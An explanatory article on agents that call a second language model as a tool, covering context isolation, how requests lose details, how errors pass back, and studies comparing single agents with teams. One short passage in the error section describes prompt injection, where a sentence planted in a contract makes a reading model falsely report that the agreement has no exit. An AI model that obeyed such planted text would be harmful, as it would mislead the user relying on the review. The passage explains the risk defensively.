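# Calling a second language model as a tool: context isolation and how errors travel back to the agent

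## What it means to call a second model as a tool

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time (a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one). Many products now let the model use tools, such as a web search, a database query or a calculator, and continue with the result. One of those tools may itself be a language model. Software companies call this arrangement "subagents" or "agents as tools", among other names, and it is now common in coding and research assistants. Developers use it to keep bulky material away from the first model, to run several jobs at once, or to pass a job to a cheaper or more specialised model. The second model works separately and sends back an answer, which the first model then builds on whether or not it is right.

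### Contexts, tool calls and the agent loop

A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and whatever its tools have returned. The model also has general knowledge from training, but its information about the particular task comes only from the context.

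A tool call is a request in a fixed format. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the form its input must take. Anthropic explains in *How tool use works* that the model outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, ordinary software performs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. It stresses that the model never runs anything itself. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, for example, its model Claude calls a tool named get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA", then tells the user that it is 15 degrees Celsius there with partly cloudy skies.

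An agent is a model that does this repeatedly. The software sends the model the task and the list of tools, the model responds with one or more tool calls, and the software runs them and sends the whole history back with the results added. This cycle, the agent loop, continues until the model responds without calling a tool or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit. The history grows with each round, and earlier results normally stay in it. The model receives only a tool's description and results, not the code behind it, so a tool that queries a database can look much the same as one that calls a second language model.

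### One call, message by message

The primary agent is the model that holds the user's task, calls tools in a loop and decides what to do with their results. A secondary model is a language model that the primary agent calls as a tool, even if both are copies of the same model. A secondary call is one use of a secondary model, from request to answer. A subagent is a secondary model that calls tools in its own loop before it answers.

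Suppose a company wants to know which of its 40 supplier contracts it can end within 30 days. The primary agent has the files and the user's instructions, and it calls a second model once per contract. Early in the conversation, the user said that contracts with an exit fee do not count.

By the time the primary agent reaches contract 17, its context holds that remark and 16 earlier answers. It outputs a tool call whose argument is a text request: "Read contract 17 and report whether the company can end it within 30 days." In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the request is the only content that the primary agent passes to an ordinary subagent, so Anthropic tells developers to include in it any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs.

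The software then opens a fresh context. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent usually starts with its own system prompt, a few details such as the working directory, the request, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not start with the conversation so far or the files that the primary agent has already read. The remark about exit fees is therefore missing unless the primary agent copied it into the request or somebody had put it in the standing files.

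The subagent might then open the contract, search it for "termination", follow a cross-reference to a schedule and read that too. The primary agent sees none of these steps, which can add up to a lot of text. *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces a run from October 2025 in which five Claude Code subagents documented parts of a software project. Each made 12 to 26 tool calls and used 55,400 to 116,100 tokens, all in under two minutes.

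The software appends only the second model's final message to the primary agent's history, where it becomes part of that agent's context. In this example, the message is "Yes. Clause 14.2 allows termination on 30 days' written notice." Claude Code adds a header marking the text as a subagent's output. It also runs subagents in the background by default, so the answer may arrive some turns after the call. Context isolation means that the two models exchange only the request and the answer, and neither has access to the rest of the other's history.

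The code for this can be very short. *Subagents*, a guide from the web-development company Vercel, gives a basic version that takes a string called "task", passes it to the subagent as its prompt, waits, and returns the text of the result. By default, each call starts without the history of earlier calls, but some systems, including Claude Code, also let the primary agent resume an earlier subagent with its history intact.

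OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes using agents as tools from handoffs. When a manager agent uses another agent as a tool, the manager remains responsible for the reply. In a handoff, a specialist takes control of the conversation and writes the next reply to the user, without a primary agent evaluating it first.

### Four forms of secondary call

Secondary calls differ in what the second model sees and what it may do. In the simplest form, the software puts a text and a question in the model's context, and the call ends after one answer. Claude Code's tool for reading web pages, WebFetch, mostly works this way. The primary agent gives it a web address and a prompt describing what to extract. The tool fetches the page, converts it to plain formatted text, and runs the prompt on up to 100,000 characters of that text in a separate model call. The primary agent receives only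 that model's answer, not the page, which is why Anthropic describes the tool as "lossy by design". For contract 17, the software would paste in the contract's text along with the question. If the notice period is in an annex in another file, a model limited to a single completion cannot open it.

A subagent could open the annex. It may start with less information, perhaps only a file path, but it can look for more. It can also take actions. In an example from Microsoft's *Agents as tools*, a travel-booking agent receives the text "Book a flight to Paris", uses its own search and booking tools, and returns "Booked Flight AF123, $450". The booking already exists when the primary agent reads this. Developers can limit such effects by limiting the tools, and a subagent that reads contracts arguably needs only search and read access. By default, a Claude Code subagent can also call subagents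 of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation, so one returned answer may rest on several others that the primary agent never sees.

An adviser works from a forked context, which is a copy of the primary agent's whole history. Anthropic's advisor tool, for instance, shows a stronger model the full transcript and returns only its advice. The adviser receives the user's remark about exit fees without anybody having to copy it, but it also receives any mistakes the primary agent has already made and the reasoning that led to them. The isolation is one-way, because the adviser's own working stays out of the primary agent's context. A model with a forked context can also do the work itself instead of advising on it. LangChain's toolkit for building agents runs subagents in an "isolated" mode by default and offers a "fork" mode for those that need to continue something already under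 way.

The last form is a model that calls itself on parts of its input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the model writes code that sends slices of a long text to further calls. If all 40 contracts were in one long file, the code would loop over them. One system can also combine these forms. For example, a system prompt printed in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives the model one function for a single completion and another for a recursive call.

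### How the result differs from that of an ordinary tool

Microsoft writes that, from the primary agent's perspective, calling an inner agent is no different from calling a weather function. This is true of the interface, but it is a poor guide to what the call returns.

A small program that adds 30 days to a date always gives the same result for the same date. It returns an error message if the date is impossible, and if the program has a fault, a programmer can find it by reading the code. A second model offers much weaker guarantees on all three points. Software usually picks each token partly at random, from probabilities the model computes, so two runs on the same contract may produce different wording and sometimes a different verdict. Developers can reduce this variation, but a model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating a mistake. Ordinary tools can also be wrong,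 for example when a database holds an outdated record, but a language model's wrong answers are written as fluently as its right ones and often cite a clause number.

The surrounding software does little to expose this kind of error either. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit, and it tells the primary agent if a server error cut the run short. Both signals concern only whether the run finished, so neither appears when a subagent finishes its run but misreads clause 14.2.

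Even a mechanical failure can look like an answer. Anthropic notes that in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.212, the text of a server error could reach Claude as if it were the content extracted from a web page. In one of Vercel's code examples, the software sends "Task completed." to the primary agent when a subagent leaves no final text.

### Where errors enter and pass

In the contract review, an error can enter or pass through at four points: the request, the second model's work, the returned answer, and the primary agent's use of that answer.

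The request for contract 17 did not mention exit fees. Suppose the contract allows termination on 30 days' notice if a fee is paid. The secondary model answers "yes", which is wrong for the user even though it correctly answers the question the model was given. A hand-off loss is a failure like this one, where the primary agent had information and left it out of the request. The primary agent will probably use nearly the same wording for all 40 contracts, so the omission could affect every contract with an exit fee.

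The second model can get a contract wrong even when the request is adequate. It might find the 30-day notice clause, for example, but miss a schedule that fixes a minimum term of three years. Even infrequent mistakes matter across 40 contracts. If each answer had a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance of a fully correct list would be 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent, and on average two answers would be wrong. The errors are probably not independent, because a model is likely to misread similar contracts in similar ways. Someone might also plant a sentence in a contract to make any AI model that reads it report that the agreement has no exit. Text written so that a model will obey it as an instruction is called prompt injection. One defence is to leave the reading to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only data of a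 fixed form.

A secondary model may carry out its tool calls or reasoning properly but leave the results out of its final message. LangChain calls this a common failure in subagents, and Vercel warns that a subagent without explicit instructions to summarise might just return "Done". A primary agent could notice that, but a missing qualification is harder to notice. For instance, the subagent may read that notice takes effect only at the end of a quarter, yet report "30 days' notice". Reports that something is absent are also ambiguous. With WebFetch, an answer that a page does not mention something may only mean that the prompt did not ask about it, and the same caution applies to a report that a contract mentions no fee.

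The primary agent cannot tell from a short answer such as "Yes, 30 days' notice" whether the request was incomplete, the contract was misread or a qualification was lost. It may also introduce its own error, such as treating "no termination clause found" as proof that the company is bound, when the search may have missed the clause. How readily it accepts an answer depends partly on its instructions. In June 2025 Willison found that the model in Claude Code was given a description of the subagent tool stating that the tool's outputs "should generally be trusted".

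The primary agent could ask another model to check the list. However, two models, or two runs of one model, may have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same contracts more often than chance would predict. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears. If nobody catches the false "yes" for contract 17, it stays in the primary agent's history. When the user next asks for termination letters, the agent will draft one for that supplier, and it will use the false entry again if asked to estimate the savings. Context poisoning is when a false statement remains in an agent's context or notes and keeps steering later steps.

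## Deciding whether to make the call

A primary agent that needs to know what a contract says can usually read the contract itself. Calling a second model uses more tokens, and information can be lost in both the request and the answer. The call is therefore worth making only if it brings a benefit that the primary agent couldn't get more easily alone. The best-known figures supporting such calls come from Anthropic, which offers such a system as a product, and they don't show how much of the benefit comes from separating the contexts.

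### Anthropic's Research system

Research is a Claude feature that answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the search and creates subagents, each of which investigates one part of the question in its own context. The lead agent reads what they return and may create more subagents. At the end, a separate agent adds citations. The lead is a primary agent, and each subagent's run is a secondary call.

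With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal evaluation. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, and a relative gain of about this size could be a rise from 10 to 19 correct answers in 100 or from 40 to 76. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the lead agent divided the work among subagents and found the answers. This task suits separate calls unusually well because no company's board depends on another's and each answer is a short list of names.

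In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. But running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the developers added rules to the prompts about how much effort to use. Under these rules, simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents, and only complex research gets more than ten.

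These figures are fairly weak evidence about the effect of separation itself, because the team had more contexts, more models at work and probably far more tokens than the single agent it beat. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent. This correlation does not show whether the tokens have to come from separate models.

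Separate contexts have the clear advantage of holding more text in total than a single agent can. In Research, a context of more than 200,000 tokens gets truncated, so subagents are a practical way to use more tokens than that. Testing whether separation helps when the material does fit requires giving the single agent and the team the same token budget.

### One agent and a team with equal budgets

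*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents given the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call, while a team had to divide it. Budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The test used multi-hop questions from the public collections FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require several facts in a chain, such as who founded a company and then where that person was born. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

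Of the five team designs, the sequential one had a planner split the question into ordered steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. The subtask-parallel design was the closest to a set of secondary calls. Its workers solved roughly independent parts at the same time, and an aggregator combined their answers. The other three designs gave the whole question to workers with different roles, to two debaters who criticised each other, or to several workers whose answers a judge compared.

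At 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct across all models and both collections. Debate, the best team, averaged 38.8 per cent and the subtask-parallel team 36.9. With 10,000 tokens the differences shrank: the single agent reached 42.6 per cent, three of the teams came within a point of it, and the subtask-parallel team reached 39.9. Most teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount those results because neither a single agent nor a team produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. Teams sometimes did better at larger budgets too. On the MuSiQue questions with 5,000 tokens, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 per cent in debate and 41.9 alone. However, they report that the single agent was never reliably worse than the best team above the smallest budget.

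Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message that somebody writes on the basis of C. The theorem states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y. It follows that the lowest error rate achievable from C can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M. The proof is short. Anyone who has C could write the message M themselves and then apply whatever rule a reader of M would use, so they can always do at least as well. In the contract review, C includes the user's remark about exit fees and M is the one-line request that omits it.

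The theorem is limited in two ways. It assumes that M depends only on C, whereas a subagent that opens a file or searches the web brings in information that the primary agent never had. It also concerns the best possible use of C, and real models often overlook things in a long context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge the second limit and tested it by damaging the context of Qwen3-30B, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70 per cent the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, however, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This last test most resembles an agent's context filling up with useless search results, although a few extra sentences are probably much easier to handle than hours of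 tool output.

The two arrangements also fail differently. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the sequential team on 72. Breadth can help. In those 72, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and it mentioned the correct answer far more often. In the 124, the team tended to wander from the question, and in 23 of them it found the right answer but left it out of its final reply.

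Tran and Kiela tested text questions without tools, so their result does not settle whether a subagent should go and read contracts. Their budgets were also upper limits, and the single agent usually spent less than the teams. Counting only thinking tokens, if anything, favours the teams, because each extra agent also needs instructions and has to read messages. *PACE* (2026), a study of coordination under fixed budgets, gives a formula for what is left:

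B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC_k) / (K × T)).

Here B is the total budget, C_k is what agent k uses for prompts and message histories, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. If B is 20,000 tokens and each C_k is 1,000, one agent working in one round has 19,000 tokens left for reasoning, while four agents working in two rounds share 16,000, or 2,000 for each of their eight calls.

### What happens when the tasks need tools

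*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five arrangements of agents on tasks that require tools. In the first, a single agent does everything in one loop. Independent agents work on the task separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents that communicate only with it. Decentralized agents debate in rounds. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between agents.

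Of the five arrangements, the centralized one is closest to secondary calls, with the orchestrator as the primary agent. But a primary agent often does most of the work itself and makes only one or two calls, and none of the five covers that case. The independent arrangement also occurs in practice, when a primary agent starts several subagents and pastes their answers together without checking them.

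The original experiments tested nine models on four benchmarks in five arrangements, for a total of 180 configurations. The revised paper adds two benchmarks with 40 configurations each, bringing the total to 260. The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The added benchmarks omit Sonnet 3.7 because Anthropic had withdrawn it. No model is more recent than 2025. The added benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, compared with 50 to 100 in the original four, so their results are less certain.

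| Benchmark | Kind of task | Centralized team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on web pages | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks with 16 tools | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Between −2% and −15% (range for all four team designs) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% |
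| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −50.3% |

These are relative changes. On Finance Agent, the average success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, and on PlanCraft it fell from 56.8 to 28.2. Kim and colleagues looked at the runs to find out why. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although the recipe took only one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched news and company filings one after another and did not get far enough in any, while a team could search them in parallel.

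Centralized teams' average result is less encouraging than their best one. Across the original four benchmarks, they succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents, and took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2. The task mattered much more than whether the system used subagents.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations by giving each team member fewer than the single agent, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all arrangements. But they also report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents as for centralized teams. Since the success rates were nearly identical, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens of some kind, perhaps in prompts and messages. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) calls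 this protocol looser than its own, which counts every agent's output, including messages, toward one shared limit. Extra tokens would normally help the teams, so the teams' losses in the table are easier to trust than their gains.

### What the error-amplification factor measures

The study reports that independent agents "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized agents by a factor of 4.4. A single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. The factor of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

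The revised paper distinguishes two measures. One is the task-level factor,

A_task = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that the system fails. According to Kim and colleagues, it lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. Working it out from the average success rates on the original four benchmarks gives 0.630 / 0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534, or 1.01, for centralized ones. A centralized team thus failed almost exactly as often as one agent.

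The 17.2 and 4.4 are values of a trace-level factor. Kim and colleagues describe it as the extra computation that arises when coordination between agents fails, and they estimate it from the tokens in each run's records. The main text gives no formula for it, so a reader cannot recompute it from the published averages in the same way. Both values still come from the original 180 configurations, although the revised paper reports a total of 260.

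The paper's explanation for the difference is plausible. Nothing compares the outputs of independent agents, so a mistake by any of them goes straight into the combined result. An orchestrator can notice that two reports conflict, or that one does not follow from its evidence. The paper's other measurements point the same way, but the effects are much smaller. Independent agents made 4.6 per cent more factual errors than a single agent, while the three arrangements with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average. Centralized teams failed to use facts established earlier in the task in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' answers critically seems to catch mistakes, but the factor of 17.2 greatly overstates the difference a user would notice.

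Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which arrangement does best. It chose correctly for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but it predicted success rates much less well, accounting for 37 per cent of the variation across six benchmarks (51 per cent in the original fit to four). A useful rule of thumb from the model is that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. There are exceptions, such as Workbench, where decentralized teams gained 5.6 per cent even though single agents already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the pattern holds for newer models, which pass that mark on more tasks, the case for splitting up work that one agent could do will weaken.

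### Several advisers, one writer

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, also argues that the pieces may not fit together even when each subagent does a reasonable job. In his example, an agent asked to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

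Copying the user's task into both requests would help with the misunderstanding, but the two subagents could still choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing and nobody specified a style in advance. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. For example, a programmer who writes a function also decides how to name things, how to handle an empty input and what counts as an error, usually without saying so. Yan concluded that developers should by default use a single agent with one continuous history.

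Yan accepted some secondary calls. In June 2025, Claude Code's subagents usually answered questions and did not write code, which he thought sensible. The subagent lacked the context to do more than answer a well-defined question, and its investigation stayed out of the main agent's history. An answer contains fewer hidden decisions than a block of code, and the main agent can ignore it without undoing anything.

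Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed the objection. Models had become better at using tools and at summarising their context for others, and Cognition had found arrangements that worked in its products. These mostly follow one rule: additional agents may contribute knowledge or judgement, but a single agent does all the writing. A subagent that only searches the web or a codebase fits this rule easily, and Yan remarks that such subagents are more like tool calls than collaboration. A second model that reviews the code also fits.

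Cognition also tried letting a cheaper model consult a more capable one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". Its own fast model, SWE-1.5, did the work and could call Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a problem looked difficult. The results were disappointing because the weaker model was poor at deciding when to ask and what to ask. Sharing a fork of its full context helped with what to ask, but the model still had to recognise when it needed help. The arrangement worked better when Claude and GPT models of similar strength consulted each other, since each could pass on work that the other did better. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem on BrowseComp-Plus with teams of OpenAI or Google models, which did badly when a weak model directed strong subagents. With Claude models, however, this combination scored 0.42, against 0.32 for a team of only strong models. A developer can't assume that calling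 a better model will make up for the weakness of a cheap primary agent.

The evidence for the single-writer rule is limited, because Yan reports experience with Cognition's own products rather than a controlled comparison of one writer and several. Cognition now also lets a manager agent divide a large project among child agents, which presumably write code. Yan says this took more work than expected, partly because manager agents assumed that child agents knew things they had never been told. Still, the rule is consistent with what others have found. Anthropic considers most coding tasks less suited to multiple agents than research, because they have fewer independent parts, and all four team designs did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified.

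### A decision procedure

None of these experiments tests a general rule for when to call a second model, but together they support a fairly cautious one. By default, the primary agent should do the work itself, particularly if a few tool calls would be enough. For larger jobs, whether a call is sensible depends on four considerations.

1. Is the subtask separable? The primary agent should be able to write down everything the second model needs, and the work should not depend on what other subagents decide along the way. Reading contract 17 passes this test if the request includes the remark about exit fees. Negotiating new terms with 40 suppliers at once probably fails it, because a concession to one may affect what the company can offer another. If the task depends on a long conversation that would be hard to summarise, the primary agent should keep it or use a forked context.

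2. Is the answer short and easy to check? A call saves the most when the second model reads a lot and returns little. If each contract is 20,000 tokens long, all 40 come to 800,000 tokens, while 40 answers of 50 tokens come to only 2,000. But a bare "yes" gives the primary agent nothing to check. An answer that quotes the termination clause and gives its number is only slightly longer, and the agent can look up the clause without reading the rest. That check will catch an invented or misquoted clause, though it may miss a schedule elsewhere that changes its meaning. If the only way to check an answer is to repeat the whole job, the call saves nothing unless the primary agent is willing to trust it.

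3. Does the subtask only read? Several subagents can search the same files without getting in one another's way. If the work changes something, whether a file, a booking or a database, it is safer for the second model to return a proposal and for the primary agent to make the change. When a subagent has to write, it should work on a part that no other agent is changing, under conventions that the request spells out.

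4. What would a wrong answer cost? Suppose a call saves an amount s in time and tokens, raises the chance that a wrong answer gets through by q, and a wrong answer costs L. The call is worth making if s is greater than q × L. If it saves $2 and adds one percentage point to the risk, it breaks even when a mistake costs $200. Sometimes q will be negative, for instance when the primary agent's context is so full that a fresh model reads more accurately, and then the call reduces the risk as well.

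This last calculation depends on q, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can estimate it by having the primary agent read a sample of the contracts itself and checking both sets of answers by hand, but a sample of 20 cannot reveal a difference of one percentage point. When q is uncertain, the developer should decide based on the size of L. If the company only wants a rough idea of how many contracts it could end, the second model's answers are probably good enough. Before the company sends a termination letter, the primary agent or a person should read the clause in the contract itself, along with any schedule that might alter it.

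## Writing the request: what the second model is told

An ordinary subagent gets almost all its information about a task from the request the primary agent writes. If that request leaves something out or contains a false statement, the subagent can read every clause of a contract correctly and still answer the wrong question.

### Why the second model does not notice the gap

The one-line request for contract 17 could have come from a conversation in which the user never mentioned exit fees, or from one in which the user ruled out contracts that have them. The secondary model receives the same request and the same contract in both cases, so it will answer "yes" with the same probability.

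Since the contract allows termination for a fee, the right answer is "yes" for the first user and "no" for the second. If the model answers "yes" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first user and at most 1 − p for the second, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The same limit applies to a more capable model, because it can't see the conversation that contains the missing fact.

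The request also contains no sign that anything is missing. A wrong file path produces an error message, but this request is a complete sentence and has an answer. A careful model might reply that the company can leave if it pays a fee. The review could then still be correct, because the primary agent has the user's remark and can apply it to that answer. But there is no particular reason in the request to mention the fee, so the model may leave it out.

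The primary agent can correct a hand-off loss only while it still has the missing information. On long tasks, the software often replaces an agent's older history with a summary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, a framework for personal AI agents, warn that a summary may drop a constraint the user stated early on. They describe such errors as silent, compounding, and impossible to recover from once the original history is gone. If a summary had dropped the remark about exit fees before the agent reached contract 17, even a careful request would have omitted it.

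### Four parts of a good request

Anthropic lists four things that each subagent in its Research system needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. The list came out of early failures. At first the developers let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

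All three interpretations of the instruction were reasonable. An objective that named the period would have kept the first subagent from researching 2021, and boundaries that gave the other two different parts of the supply chain would have prevented the duplication. The subagents had no way to coordinate, and the lead agent couldn't correct them midway. In the system as Anthropic described it in 2025, the lead waits for a whole set of subagents to finish before it continues, so it can't act on problems caused by a vague request until then. Anthropic gives no figure for how much the fuller requests helped.

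A request can also specify too much. Yan reports that Cognition's manager agents tended to be overly prescriptive, which backfired when the manager did not know the codebase well. For example, a manager that has not read the code may tell a subagent to change the wrong function. It seems safer to state the goal, the constraints and the established facts, and to let the model that will read the files choose the method.

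### How often a needed detail goes missing

Hand-off losses are usually hard to count because somebody has to judge whether a paraphrase kept the important part. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this judgment by checking for exact names, which a program either contains or lacks.

In their benchmark, a model must build an AI agent for a business. In the main set-up, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user and passes the coding to a subagent. Each call to the subagent has two free-text fields, "task" and "context", and starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain in the workspace. The orchestrator's instructions require it to describe the task clearly and include relevant context, but do not require it to copy technical details word for word.

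One such detail is how documents reach the finished program. The orchestrator's system prompt specifies that a document arrives in a field named "file_data". If the orchestrator doesn't pass this name on, the subagent has to guess it. Srivastava and colleagues describe a case, similar to the running example, in which the program has to review a commercial contract for breaches of company policy. The orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent's code looked for fields named "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never received the contract. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, and someone who saw only the score might have thought the program had read the contract and reviewed it with mediocre results.

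The researchers audited all 292 builds that had produced code, from seven models. They ran two checks, each on the three tasks where it applied. The first failed a build if its code never mentioned "file_data". The second failed a build if the evaluator rejected at least half of its answers for breaking the required format. They then assigned each failure to one of three causes:

- **Hand-off loss:** the orchestrator had the field name, but none of its requests contained it.
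- **Elicitation gap:** the orchestrator never obtained the name, for instance because it did not ask the business user.
- **Implementation error:** a request contained the name and the subagent still got it wrong.

The audit found 29 hand-off losses, or 9.9 per cent of all builds. All of them involved "file_data", so among the 126 builds where a document had to arrive this way, the rate was 23 per cent. Of the 25 answer-format failures, 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors. The rate of hand-off loss is a lower bound, because when the orchestrator passed on a name only after the code was written, the audit counted that as an implementation error. The rate also doesn't measure lost business rules, which are harder to trace.

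| Model | Builds with a hand-off loss (of 18) | Builds that failed to read documents in the maker's own harness (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | not tested |

The last column comes from builds in two harnesses (software that runs a model as an agent), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Here the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, so there was no hand-off, and none of the three models failed to read its documents. The comparison is imperfect because these agents found the field name in a file they could open at any time, and because Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens per build with Opus 5 and 3 times as many with Opus 4.8. But the extra tokens are unlikely to explain a missing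 name. Elicitation gaps remained, since two builds in these harnesses never asked for the required answer fields.

Contract review had 24 of the 29 hand-off losses, from 42 builds, while summarising customer calls had one. The specification for the calls task told the reader to decode "file_data", whereas the one for contract review had no section on the interface. Contract review builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others, but weaker models had more of the losses and would probably have scored lower anyway.

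Srivastava and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose track of details over a long task, but they did not test this. They plan to address it by giving the subagent the specification as a file. This should work for anything that has to be exact, such as a file path, a clause number or the user's own wording, because the orchestrator would not have to paraphrase it. It would not close the elicitation gaps, because the primary agent can't pass on requirements it never found out. The best model obtained only 65 per cent of the requirements that the simulated user could have supplied, compared with 83 per cent for human participants.

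### Choosing what to pass on

One way to avoid omitting something important from a request is to include the primary agent's whole history. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The orchestrator in this system can only create a subagent or end the task, and never works on the task itself. For each subagent, it specifies an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. It has up to ten attempts at each task.

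The test used 50 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. It compared three versions that differed only in the context given to the subagents. In the first, they received only the instruction. In the second, they received the orchestrator's full context. In the third, they received what was relevant to the subtask, selected and condensed by the orchestrator.

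| Context given to the subagent | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.47 | 81.48 | 75.00 | 86.00 |
| Full | 94.74 | 77.78 | 75.00 | 84.00 |
| Selected | 100.00 | 88.89 | 75.00 | 96.00 |

According to Ruan and colleagues, subagents without context failed because they lacked important results and small clues from earlier steps, while full context often included irrelevant material that made the model use its context less well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The reported averages of 86 and 96 per cent also don't match the percentages for each level, which fit 19 tasks at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 4 at level 3. With those task counts, the subagents solved 42 tasks with no context, 42 with full context and 46 with selected context, or 84, 84 and 92 per cent.

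A lead of four tasks in 50 is small. Even if selected context had won on four tasks and lost on none, two equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided 12.5 per cent of the time. The ranking is therefore tentative, and the tie between no context and full context may mean very little.

The "no context" subagents still saw the user's original question, because the prompt that Ruan and colleagues print for GAIA subagents includes it regardless of what context the orchestrator passes. The experiment therefore tests the loss of earlier findings more than the loss of the user's request. Including the original question is a simple safeguard, since ordinary software can do it without relying on the orchestrator's judgement. For the contract review, the software would need to copy all of the user's messages, because the remark about exit fees may not have been in the first one.

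When Ruan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the much smaller Qwen3-8B as orchestrator but kept Gemini 3 Flash for the subagents, accuracy on GAIA fell from 80.0 to 57.0 per cent. Training the small model on about 2,000 examples of orchestration raised accuracy to 68.5 per cent. Besides writing requests, the orchestrator decides how to divide the task and when to stop, so poor requests probably explain only part of the fall.

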